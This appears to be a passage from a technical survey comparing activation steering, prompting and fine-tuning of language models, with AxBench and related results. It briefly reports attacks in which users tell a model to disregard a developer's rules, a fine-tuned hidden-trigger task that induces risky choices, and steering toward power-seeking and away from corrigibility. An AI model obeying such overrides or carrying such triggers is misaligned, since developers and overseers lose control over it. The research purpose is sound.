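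The comparison is inexact because the new concepts were simple topics such as baseball, while LoRA's score came from the original list. Prompting also improved on the simpler topics and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage, since chat models are trained to respond to prompts. This matters for measuring how well features capture concepts, but an operator choosing a method has no reason to give up the advantage. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a form of controlled damage and see its main value in research.

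### Learning the vector from preferences

Several of the AxBench researchers soon produced a better way of training vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call it Reference-free Preference Steering, or RePS. Earlier training only made responses with the concept more likely. RePS uses pairs of responses to the same question, one with the concept (y⁺) and one without it (y), and trains the vector to make the first more likely than the second:

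Δ = β · log p(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log p(y)/|y|

Here p is the probability that the edited model gives a response, and |y| is the response's length in tokens. Dividing by |y| avoids penalising longer responses. The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the concept response is unlikely under the unedited model. Training minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose β is 1, and the average log probability per token is −2 for the concept response and −1 for the plain one. Then Δ = −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two values, Δ becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. A second term rewards the plain response when the vector's direction is removed from the hidden state.

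RePS also varies the strength at random during training so that the vector works over a range of strengths. The finished edit still adds a fixed vector at one layer.

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | LoRA trained with RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.631 |
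| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.950 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.982 |

On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, RePS closed about three quarters of the gap between mean difference and prompting. On the smallest model, it beat prompting at layer 10 and lost at layer 20. The vector reached 82–83% of prompting's score on each of the three larger models, so there is no sign that the remaining gap closes with size. (The last two models had only 100 concepts and could write longer responses, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.)

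The preference objective accounts for only part of the gain. A vector trained with the older objective, but with random strengths and a careful search for settings, scored 0.788 on Gemma-2-9B. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the older objective scored 1.219 and RePS scored 1.230, almost the same.

LoRA's results show how much a ranking can depend on the training recipe. When trained with RePS, LoRA beat prompting on the smallest model, although it had lost to prompting in the original benchmark. On the larger models, it scored well below a single vector. Wu and colleagues say that a longer search for settings might have improved LoRA's scores.

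By 2026, some edits had outperformed prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) recorded how an instruction changed the model's hidden states, then trained vectors in all layers to make the same changes without the instruction. One fixed vector per layer scored 0.783 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.053 on Gemma-2-9B, above prompting on the first and just below it on the second. Letting the strength vary from token to token raised the scores to 0.871 and 1.120, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. The flow edit that Jin and colleagues trained also beat prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte's edits, however, still need a working prompt to learn from.

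### General aims and exact wording

Average scores hide large differences between kinds of request. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that sets the same aim at three increasingly specific levels. For example, the model might have to express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing decisions as its own at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third. The benchmark has eight concepts at each level for personality, sentiment and features of language. The training pairs differ in as few words as possible, which suits mean difference better than AxBench's data did.

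The table gives the personality scores for Gemma-2-9B. They are again harmonic means of ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, but the scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Method | General aim | Particular manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Mean difference | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Over all three domains and levels, prompting averaged 3.10, RePS 2.56 and mean difference 1.98. For general aims, however, both vectors did slightly better than the prompt. For exact wording, the mean-difference vector did no better than the unsteered model, probably because a particular word needs strong steering at one point and none elsewhere. Xu and colleagues suggest that many AxBench concepts are similarly specific, which would help explain prompting's lead there.

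The case for prompting over steering is therefore strongest when the request is precise. A steering vector may work equally well for making the tone warmer, but an operator who wants a certain phrase or format is better off asking for it in the prompt.

### Combining prompts and vectors

An operator can also combine prompts and vectors. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested each method and the combination on writing summaries, a more practical task than inserting concepts. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. To control topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, they computed a mean-difference vector for each property from 100 pairs of examples.

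On the smallest Llama model, the vector could raise sentiment more than a prompt could. Without either, summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08, where zero is neutral. A prompt asking for an optimistic view raised this to 0.27. The vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, prompts and vectors were about equally strong, because prompting improved more with model size.

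Prompts had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Vectors did little harm at low strengths, but above strength 2 the models began to invent facts that fit the target property, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, the models kept repeating the same words. Toxicity was the hardest property to induce. Vectors alone had little effect on it until they were strong enough to ruin the text, probably because of the models' safety training.

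Combining a vector with a matching prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a vector strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At high strengths, however, the combination damaged the text more than the vector did alone.

These results count against the strongest sceptical view, that a vector adds nothing to a good prompt. But Braun and colleagues used short, handwritten prompts, and longer ones like those in AxBench might have left less room for improvement. Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar benefit for formatting requests, such as dividing an answer into sections. With a prompt alone, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time, and adding a trained edit raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On a 7-billion-parameter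 Mistral model, compliance rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

As recently as October 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough* described prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is taken into account. For ordinary requests to chat models, that is a fair reading of the evidence.

### What AxBench leaves out

AxBench measures how well each method draws out abilities a model already has. Gemma, for example, can already mention rental equipment or use C++ syntax when told to. The benchmark does not test whether a method can teach new facts or skills, which is a main reason to change a model's weights. LoRA was also trained on only 72 short examples per concept. LoRA's low scores are therefore evidence about small adjustments of style and content, but only weak evidence about training on large amounts of new material.

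The tests also leave out long tasks. A response of 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, and every test consists of one question and one answer. Over a long conversation, an instruction might lose its influence, and small errors from an edit might build up. The benchmark of Xu and colleagues also has no long conversations, long documents or use of external tools.

Finally, AxBench doesn't test what happens when users try to override a developer's standing instruction, as they may in a real product. Prompting is vulnerable to this because it relies on the model's readiness to follow instructions, including the user's. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules about what a model must avoid, while users told the model to disregard them. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher is better, a standing instruction placed before the user's text scored 0.427 on the 12-billion-parameter model, and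 a RePS vector scored 0.870. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734.

The vector had an advantage only under attack. When Wu and colleagues tested suppressing ordinary AxBench concepts without attacks, prompts did better on every model. The position of the developer's instruction also mattered in a second kind of attack, in which the user's text contained many examples of the rule being broken. Repeating the instruction after that text worked about as well as the vector, but the model was then prone to reveal the instruction to the user.

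## The case for nonlinear and input-dependent edits

A fixed vector pushes every hidden state the same way. Defenders of more flexible edits think this is why vectors did worse than prompts on AxBench. They argue that the useful direction may change with context, and that the hidden states may lie on a curved set, so a straight push moves them into regions the model doesn't normally use.

### When the useful direction reverses

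Suppose an operator wants truthful answers to yes-or-no questions about whether statements are true. In a two-dimensional hidden state, increasing the first coordinate pushes the answer towards "yes", and the second coordinate is 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false. True statements then need a shift of (1, 0), and false ones need (−1, 0). With equal numbers of each, the average shift is (0, 0), which has no effect at any strength. If three quarters of the examples are true statements, the average is (0.5, 0), which pushes answers about false statements towards "yes".

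A gated edit, which turns a push on or off depending on the state, solves this problem:

h' = h + ReLU(h₂)·(1, 0) + ReLU(−h₂)·(−1, 0)

Here h₂ is the second coordinate. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the edit pushes true statements only towards "yes" and false statements only towards "no".

The edit in this example must depend on the input, but it can be linear. ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂) equals h₂, so the edit sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁ + h₂, h₂), which is multiplication by a matrix. A different aim would require a nonlinear edit. Let the first coordinate stand for confidence, and let h₂ = 0 mark unsettled questions. The edit must now add (1, 0) for both true and false statements and (−1, 0) for unsettled ones. No straight-line formula in h₂ gives 1, −1 and 1 at the points −1, 0 and 1, but the gated formula 2ReLU(h₂) + 2ReLU(−h₂) − 1 does.

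### Gates that copy a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte, who train edits to copy a prompt's effect, found that an instruction moves some tokens' hidden states a long way and others hardly at all. Their edit imitates this with a gate:

h' = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · z

Training adjusts the direction z, along with the vector w and the number b that control the gate, either to bring the edited states close to the prompted ones or to make the prompted response likely. The gate is never negative, so it can switch a push off but can't reverse it.

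Gating a vector greatly improved compliance with formatting requests but did not help with AxBench concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, a trained fixed vector at one layer raised formatting compliance only from 11.4% to 13.4%, while a gated vector raised it to 66.1% and the prompt to 85.7%. For AxBench concepts, Heyman and Vandeputte trained both edits on the same model to copy the prompt's hidden states at one layer. The fixed vector scored 0.903 and the gated one 0.900.

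Editing every layer also reduced the need for gates. In tests of personality traits on Llama-3.2-3B, with coherence held at the level prompting achieves, adding a gate to a single-layer edit raised the average trait score from 57 to 67 out of 100. When every layer was edited, fixed vectors scored 96 and gated vectors scored 93. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a fixed vector to the tokens where it is appropriate. If so, the model's nonlinear layers supply some of the input dependence that the edit lacks.

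*One Token Can Be Enough* gives conditions under which shifting an existing token's state by a fixed displacement reproduces exactly what an added prompt token would contribute. The result covers one attention step, with the other tokens' states held fixed, and applies to a whole family of hidden states. Outside that family, the error is at most a constant times the distance from it. A fixed edit can therefore copy a prompt well on some inputs and poorly on others.

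### Rotations and curves

Rotation methods change a hidden state's direction but keep its length. Let v be a vector of length one, θ the angle between h and v, and u the direction at right angles to v in the plane that contains both. Turning h to a new angle θ' gives

h' = ‖h‖(cos θ' · v + sin θ' · u)

In the earlier example with v = (1, 0), such an edit turned (3, 4) into (4, 3). Adding v at strength 2.33 would have given (5.33, 4), which points in the same direction but is a third longer. After rescaling, the next step receives the same input in both cases, and the extra length matters only because it makes later updates smaller relative to the state. Such a rotation is thus close to adding a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the state.

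Curved paths depart further from fixed vectors. If hidden states lie on a circle of radius 1, an edit that moves a state halfway along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) puts it at (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle. An edit can instead follow a straight line through the squares of the coordinates, which traces a curve through the states themselves. The squares also run from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but their halfway point, (0.5, 0.5), corresponds to the state (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle.

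Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply this idea with polynomial kernel PCA. This version of principal component analysis works with products of two or three coordinates, through the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ with p equal to 2 or 3. If φ maps a hidden state to its main components in the new description, and z is the scaled difference between the two groups' averages there, the edit is

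h' = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + r

The inverse φ⁻¹ is approximate, so the method adds back the remainder r = h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)), which is the part of the state the components missed. With p = 1, the method reduces to steering with ordinary PCA.

To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress hidden states into a few coordinates. They divided the distance between two states along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed coordinates. Many ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts. However, the ratio can also be high without curvature, since a decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 on a flat surface. More direct evidence comes from splitting the states for one behaviour, corrigibility, into clusters and computing a separate vector for each. These local vectors pointed in clearly different directions from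 the overall vector.

Raval and colleagues then compared Curveball with a mean-difference vector on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table give the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the behaviour in two-option questions. The last four give the rise in a judge's score (out of 100) for free-form answers.

| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
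|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball won seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions but only three of the eight on free-form answers, where the fixed vector won four. Its advantage is therefore not general, and the cause is uncertain because Curveball varies both the size and the direction of the edit from state to state. Raval and colleagues did not test a linear edit with variable strength, which would have separated the two effects.

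### Following a gradient

Another way to vary the direction is to ask a classifier which way to go. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognise several traits from a hidden state. Their method, K-Steering, then moves the state against the gradient of a loss L:

h' = h − α∇L(h)

L is the average classifier score for the unwanted traits minus the average for the wanted ones. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so the edit would be a fixed vector. A nonlinear classifier gives different directions for different hidden states. It also handles several traits in one calculation, whereas averaging separate vectors can dilute each of them.

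Oozeer and colleagues tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles on models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For single tones on OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised the probability of the wanted tone by 0.37, compared with 0.11 for mean difference. With three tones at once, the gains fell to 0.09 and 0.04. These probabilities come from a second classifier of the same design, applied to hidden states in the last layer. Support for K-Steering was weaker when a language model judged the text itself. K-Steering won 10 of the 15 comparisons judged this way, which were chosen because it had its largest leads there according to the classifier. When they edited all layers instead of one, they found no clear winner. Heyman and Vandeputte found much the same with gates.

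To remove a trait, K-Steering uses a reflection that preserves length:

h' = h − 2(h·g / g·g)g

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's score for that trait. If g = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4). The edit would be linear if g were fixed, but it is nonlinear because the method recomputes g for each state. The method beat removing a mean-difference direction on six of ten debating styles, but lost on five of six tones and tied on the other. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a rotation method that needs no training, raises the practical objection that K-Steering's classifier covers only a fixed set of traits.

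Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, follow a gradient in many small steps. They estimate how much more common a hidden state is among positive examples than among negative ones:

B(h) = log p₊(h) − log p₋(h) = w·φ(h) + b

Here φ(h) is a list of random polynomial combinations of the state's coordinates, and logistic regression supplies w and b. The state then moves in the direction that raises B fastest:

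dh/dt = ∇B(h) / ‖∇B(h)‖

The hidden state moves for a chosen time T, which sets the strength of the edit. A computer approximates this movement in short steps and recalculates the direction at each one. Adding a fixed vector is the special case of one step in a constant direction.

Under this framework, mean difference is the right choice when the positive and negative states form two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centres μ₊ and μ₋. With the spread set to 1, the gradient of B is −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋. The h cancels, so the best direction is the same for every state. For clouds of other shapes, the best direction generally varies from state to state.

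Zhao and colleagues compared their method with fixed vectors and with two linear edits, MiMiC and Linear-AcT, which learn to rescale the state as well as shift it. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative.

| Method | Type of edit | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 29.0 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
| Mean difference | Fixed vector | 35.0 | 45.9 | 51.7 |
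| Linear probe | Fixed vector | 34.7 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| MiMiC | Linear | 37.2 | 45.5 | 53.9 |
| Linear-AcT | Linear | 35.1 | 46.0 | 52.4 |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | Rotation | 36.0 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| ODESteer, one step | Nonlinear | 40.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| ODESteer, many steps | Nonlinear | 42.2 | 59.9 | 63.2 |

These results are some of the best evidence that nonlinearity itself can help, because the linear edits in the table also depend on the input. ODESteer beat the better linear edit by 5 to 14 points on these models, though by less than 3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Both linear edits match the overall distribution of hidden states, so a linear edit trained directly on the task might have done better.

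A single step along the nonlinear gradient gave most of the improvement over the linear probe, and the many small steps added the rest. The single step's share was 81% to 88% on TruthfulQA and 53% to 78% for helpfulness, where the overall gains were smaller. The rotation method did well on two of the three models but had drawbacks in other tests. It keeps the length of the hidden state, but this evidently does not guarantee natural text. On Falcon-7B, it cut toxicity from 0.257 to 0.193 but raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model, from 16 to 84.

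### Edits written from a description

All the methods above need new examples for each behaviour. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, remove this requirement with a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as part of another model. Given a description s of the wanted concept and the user's request x, it produces a steering vector H(s, x):

h' = h + H(s, x)

Sun and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 16,000 AxBench concepts and tested it on 500 others. A version that saw only the description scored 0.373 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B. A version that also read the hidden states for the user's request scored 0.608 and 0.934. Reading the request helped, although the better version also had extra attention layers. Prompting still scored higher, at 0.762 and 1.091. The hypernetworks had 2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters, as many as the models they steered.

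HyperSteer computes one vector per request and adds it at every token. FLAS, the flow method of Jin and colleagues, calculates a new push for every token and at every step. It learns a velocity v(h, t, c), which depends on the current hidden states h, the time t and the concept description c. The edit follows this velocity from time 0 to time T in N equal steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

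Jin and colleagues use N = 3 steps over a total time of T = 2, so each step lasts two thirds of a unit of time. For example, suppose the velocity is v = (1, h₁) and the path starts at (0, 0). The first step leads to (0.67, 0). The velocity there is (1, 0.67), so the second step leads to (1.33, 0.44), and the third ends at (2, 1.33). The exact curve ends at (2, 2), so three steps get closer to it than a single step of length 2, which would use the starting velocity throughout and end at (2, 0).

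FLAS computes the velocity with a block that closely resembles an extra transformer layer. The block attends to an encoding of the description, then to the current and earlier tokens, and then applies a feed-forward network. Training adjusts only the block, so that the steered model assigns high probability to responses containing the concept. Jin and colleagues vary T between 0.5 and 2 during training so that T can later be used to set the steering strength. They also add a penalty when the block's final steps for different concepts point in the same direction.

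The training data came from AxBench's roughly 16,000 concepts, with 500 held out. The table gives scores for 100 of the training concepts with new requests, and for 100 of the held-out concepts. The other methods' scores come from earlier papers.

| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, held-out | 9B, training concepts | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
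| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On the 2-billion-parameter model, FLAS beat prompting by a wide margin using one strength for all concepts, whereas AxBench chose the best strength for each concept when it tested vectors. On the larger model, FLAS's lead on held-out concepts was only 0.022. This could easily be due to chance, since Jin and colleagues estimate that a sample of 100 concepts can miss the average for all 500 by 0.038 on the smaller model. The comparison also mixes two sets of held-out concepts, because AxBench did not publish its list. FLAS responses could also run to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's limit, which gave the concept more room to appear.

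### What explains the FLAS result

Jin and colleagues' tests show that taking several steps improves steering, but not that effective steering requires curved paths of several steps, as they conclude. On held-out concepts with the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with a single step, above prompting's 0.762. It scored 0.970 with two steps, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten.

Together with the HyperSteer results, these scores suggest that most of the improvement comes from making the edit depend on the input. A vector generated from the description alone scored 0.373, one that also took account of the request scored 0.608, a single push that varied by token scored 0.837, and three such pushes scored 1.015. The networks and held-out concepts differ, so the sizes of these gains are only rough, but more than two thirds of the total rise was already present with a single push, which moves each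 hidden state in a straight line.

Even the gain from extra steps may come from added computation rather than curvature. Each step runs the same block again, so three steps use three times as much computation as one. Jin and colleagues found that adding more blocks made no difference, but they tested this only with three steps. Running three blocks in a single step would better test whether the gain comes from the path or from the extra computation.

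Paths for different concepts start in a shared direction, bend, and then separate. The early steps had a cosine below 0.25 with the later ones, which were closely aligned with each other. The training penalty may have produced some of this bend, because it discourages similarity between concepts only at the final step. The variation between tokens is harder to attribute to the penalty. The total pushes at two tokens had an average cosine of only 0.29, while a fixed vector would give 1.

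FLAS has far more parameters than a steering vector, but this matters less than it first appears because one FLAS block serves every concept. The block has 97.6 million parameters, or about 6,100 for each of its 16,000 training concepts. A steering vector for the smaller model has 2,304, so FLAS uses fewer parameters per concept than three vectors would.

The difference in training data is a bigger problem for the comparison. Each vector or LoRA in AxBench learned from the 72 responses for its own concept, while FLAS trained on the full set of more than a million. The prompted model had no special training. FLAS needed the extra data, because it overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. A fair comparison would use a LoRA trained on the same million responses, with the concept described in the prompt. Jin and colleagues did not test one, so their results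 don't establish that editing hidden states beats light fine-tuning. The results do show that a trained edit can carry out new requests from a description alone, which no single vector can do.

This ability made generation take 52% longer on the smaller model and 39% longer on the larger one, while a fixed vector added almost no time. Jin and colleagues expect better-optimised code to roughly halve the overhead.

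### The objection from flexible maps

A sufficiently flexible edit can succeed without revealing anything about how a model stores a concept. In the extreme case, an edit near the output could contain a second language model that chose every word and set the hidden state to produce it. The edit would control the text perfectly but make almost no use of the first model's own representations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turn this worry into a theorem. They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher looks for a reversible map φ from hidden states to coordinates that stand for the algorithm's variables. The test is to run the network on one input, replace a variable's coordinates with those from another input, and map the result back:

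h' = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The swap is an activation edit, and it is generally nonlinear when φ is nonlinear.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The proof needs a few conditions that they consider reasonable in practice, mainly that different inputs always give different hidden states and that, at every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it. The map φ can then act as a look-up table that identifies the inputs from their hidden states and sends each swap to a state that produces the required answer.

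Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of held-out swaps, even though they could not do the task. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. In a related result, Hsu and colleagues found that random directions with a trained strength did better than proper directions with a fixed strength.

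None of this is a problem for an operator who only wants a certain behaviour, but it weakens conclusions about how models work. Jin and colleagues take their curved paths as a sign that earlier ideas about the geometry of hidden states are incomplete. The paths show how their block learned to reach its target, but a straighter path may also have been possible.

One reply is that a good explanation must also work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on unseen inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this to an older philosophical puzzle about how almost any physical system can count as running almost any program if any mapping is allowed. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best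 guides to which mappings should count. FLAS does well by this standard, since it works on concepts it never trained on, but its ability to generalise might come from the trained block instead of the model.

Another reply is to measure how flexible an edit must be to work. In the Pythia experiments, complex maps worked at every stage of training, while simpler ones worked only after the model had learned more. Success with a simple map is therefore better evidence about the model than success with a complex one. For the same reason, success with ODESteer's logistic regression on polynomial features is better evidence than success with a FLAS block of 97.6 million parameters.

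The two sides also disagree about how much models store nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues reply that researchers have yet to identify a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained language model. The circle in which models arrange the days of the week need not be an exception, because a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. If Geiger and colleagues are right, nonlinear edits probably succeed more because they adapt the change to each input than because they follow curves in how models store concepts.

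## The case that trained edits can match fine-tuning

A LoRA and a trained edit both change the hidden states that one layer passes to the next. Some researchers conclude that the two are forms of the same operation, and that a well-placed edit should be able to do most of what fine-tuning does. Their argument begins with algebra that is exact for a single matrix but only approximate for a whole model.

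### One formula for both

A weight matrix W takes an input h and returns Wh + b, where the bias b is a fixed vector that many models leave out. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and b with b + Δb, so the output becomes

(W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb) = (Wh + b) + (ΔW·h + Δb)

The first bracket on the right is the old output, so a weight change has exactly the same effect as adding ΔW·h + Δb to the matrix's output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this form to sort the methods. Full fine-tuning of a matrix changes both W and b, LoRA changes W through its two thin matrices, and a steering vector supplies only the constant Δb. Researchers can also multiply either kind of change by a strength, then compare the downsides of LoRA and a steering vector as the strength rises.

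A steering vector is constant, so it cannot reproduce a change that depends on h. When the changes cancel out on average, as with the true and false statements in the previous section, the best constant is zero. But a steering vector can come close when the inputs hardly differ in the part of h that determines the change. Suppose ΔW adds half of the first coordinate to the second. For the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 4), the added terms are (0, 1.5) and (0, 2.5), and the steering vector (0, 2) is only 0.5 away from each.

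### When fine-tuning learns a vector

In some cases, fine-tuning learns something close to a single vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on data that only hints at a fact. In one task, they trained the model to choose the risky option in many scenarios that never used the word "risky", then tested whether it would describe itself as a risk-taker. In another, they trained it on the distances from an anonymous "City 12345" to other cities, then asked it to name the city.

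A LoRA trained in one layer learned a single direction. The vector it added was recorded at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1, although their size and sign could still vary from token to token.

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly. The vectors matched or beat LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the main test. For the city task, the team added the vector only at the code name's tokens, so the edit depended on the input in a simple way.

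In the trigger task, the model had to choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Surprisingly, adding the same trained vector to the last token of every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector makes later attention heads attend to the trigger, so a constant edit in one layer can have an effect in later layers that depends on the prompt. However, each of these tasks involves one concept that the model already had, and a single direction may not be enough to match fine-tuning on broader data.

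Preference training gives a theoretical reason to expect single directions. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the last step of the model, where each token y in the vocabulary has a vector e(y) and its score is the product h·e(y). When two possible next tokens are compared, the denominators of the softmax cancel:

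log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) = h·(e(y⁺) − e(y⁻))

The fastest way to widen the gap is to move h along e(y⁺) − e(y⁻), which is the same direction for every prompt. *MetaSteer* infers from this that DPO acts, for small changes, roughly like adding a fixed vector. The equation is exact, but it covers one pair of tokens. A whole response involves many pairs with different directions, and the equation doesn't guarantee that one vector will work for all of them.

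In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a LoRA's effect remains when it is converted into a steering vector. They multiply the LoRA's weight change by a strength s and compute how fast the hidden state changes as s rises from zero. Averaging this rate over many prompts gives the steering vector, which keeps only the linear part of the LoRA's effect. For example, if a coordinate rises by 2s + s², the vector supplies 2s, which is 2 of the 3 units of change at full strength (s = 1). They prove that the error from dropping the nonlinear part grows at most in proportion to s² times a measure of how sharply the hidden state curves as s changes.

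They trained LoRAs for three styles (heavy analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on about 10,000 examples each, then tested every combination on three models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Vectors made from the LoRAs produced the wanted style 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method and 79.9% for the combined LoRAs. The vectors' lead over other steering methods came mostly from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and was only 0.7 points on Gemma-4-E2B. Converting the LoRAs to vectors reduced the success rate for bullet points from 94.4% to 65.9%, and the rate for analogies fell much further, from 74.8% to 19.8%. Part of the loss arose because the vectors acted in one layer and the LoRAs in all of them, which is a separate issue from the straight-line approximation.

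### ReFT: training a low-rank edit

If a constant is too little, an edit can learn its own version of ΔW·h. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, proposed this as a replacement for LoRA, a year before they built AxBench. Their main method, LoReFT, replaces the hidden state by

h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R has a small number r of orthonormal rows, so Rh gives r coordinates of the hidden state h. The edit replaces these coordinates with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training sets R, W and b using labelled examples and the same procedure as ordinary fine-tuning.

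With two dimensions and r = 1, let R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 1. The edit then replaces the first coordinate with the second coordinate plus one. It sends (3, 4) to (5, 4) and (3, −4) to (−3, −4), which are changes of (2, 0) and (−6, 0). Setting W = R would cancel the Wh and Rh terms and leave h' = h + Rᵀb, which adds the same steering vector to every hidden state. LoReFT is therefore a linear edit that includes adding a fixed vector as a special case. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that a rank of 4 is often enough, which comes to about 33,000 numbers per edit in a model of width 4,096.

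A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the requirement of right angles and the subtraction:

h' = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

Apart from b, this is LoRA's formula. LoRA adds the low-rank correction BAh to the output of a weight matrix. DiReFT adds a correction of the same form directly to h, which the residual stream carries forward without multiplying it by a weight matrix.

The table compares LoReFT with LoRA on average accuracy over eight commonsense tasks and four arithmetic tasks. The number of trained parameters was about 0.03% of the model's total for LoReFT and 0.7% to 0.8% for LoRA.

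| Tasks and model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3-8B | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 |

LoReFT scored higher than LoRA on commonsense questions, where the model only names an answer, and lower on arithmetic, where it writes out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that answer length is part of the reason, because they edit only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and the influence of those edits fades as the answer grows. They took the LoRA scores from earlier papers. DoRA, an improved LoRA, came much closer to LoReFT than LoRA did on the commonsense questions, scoring 85.2 on Llama-3-8B against LoReFT's 86.6.

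The comparison included full fine-tuning only for smaller classification models and for instruction following. In instruction following, answers from Llama-2 7B with LoReFT beat those from an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% after full fine-tuning and 81.5% with LoRA.

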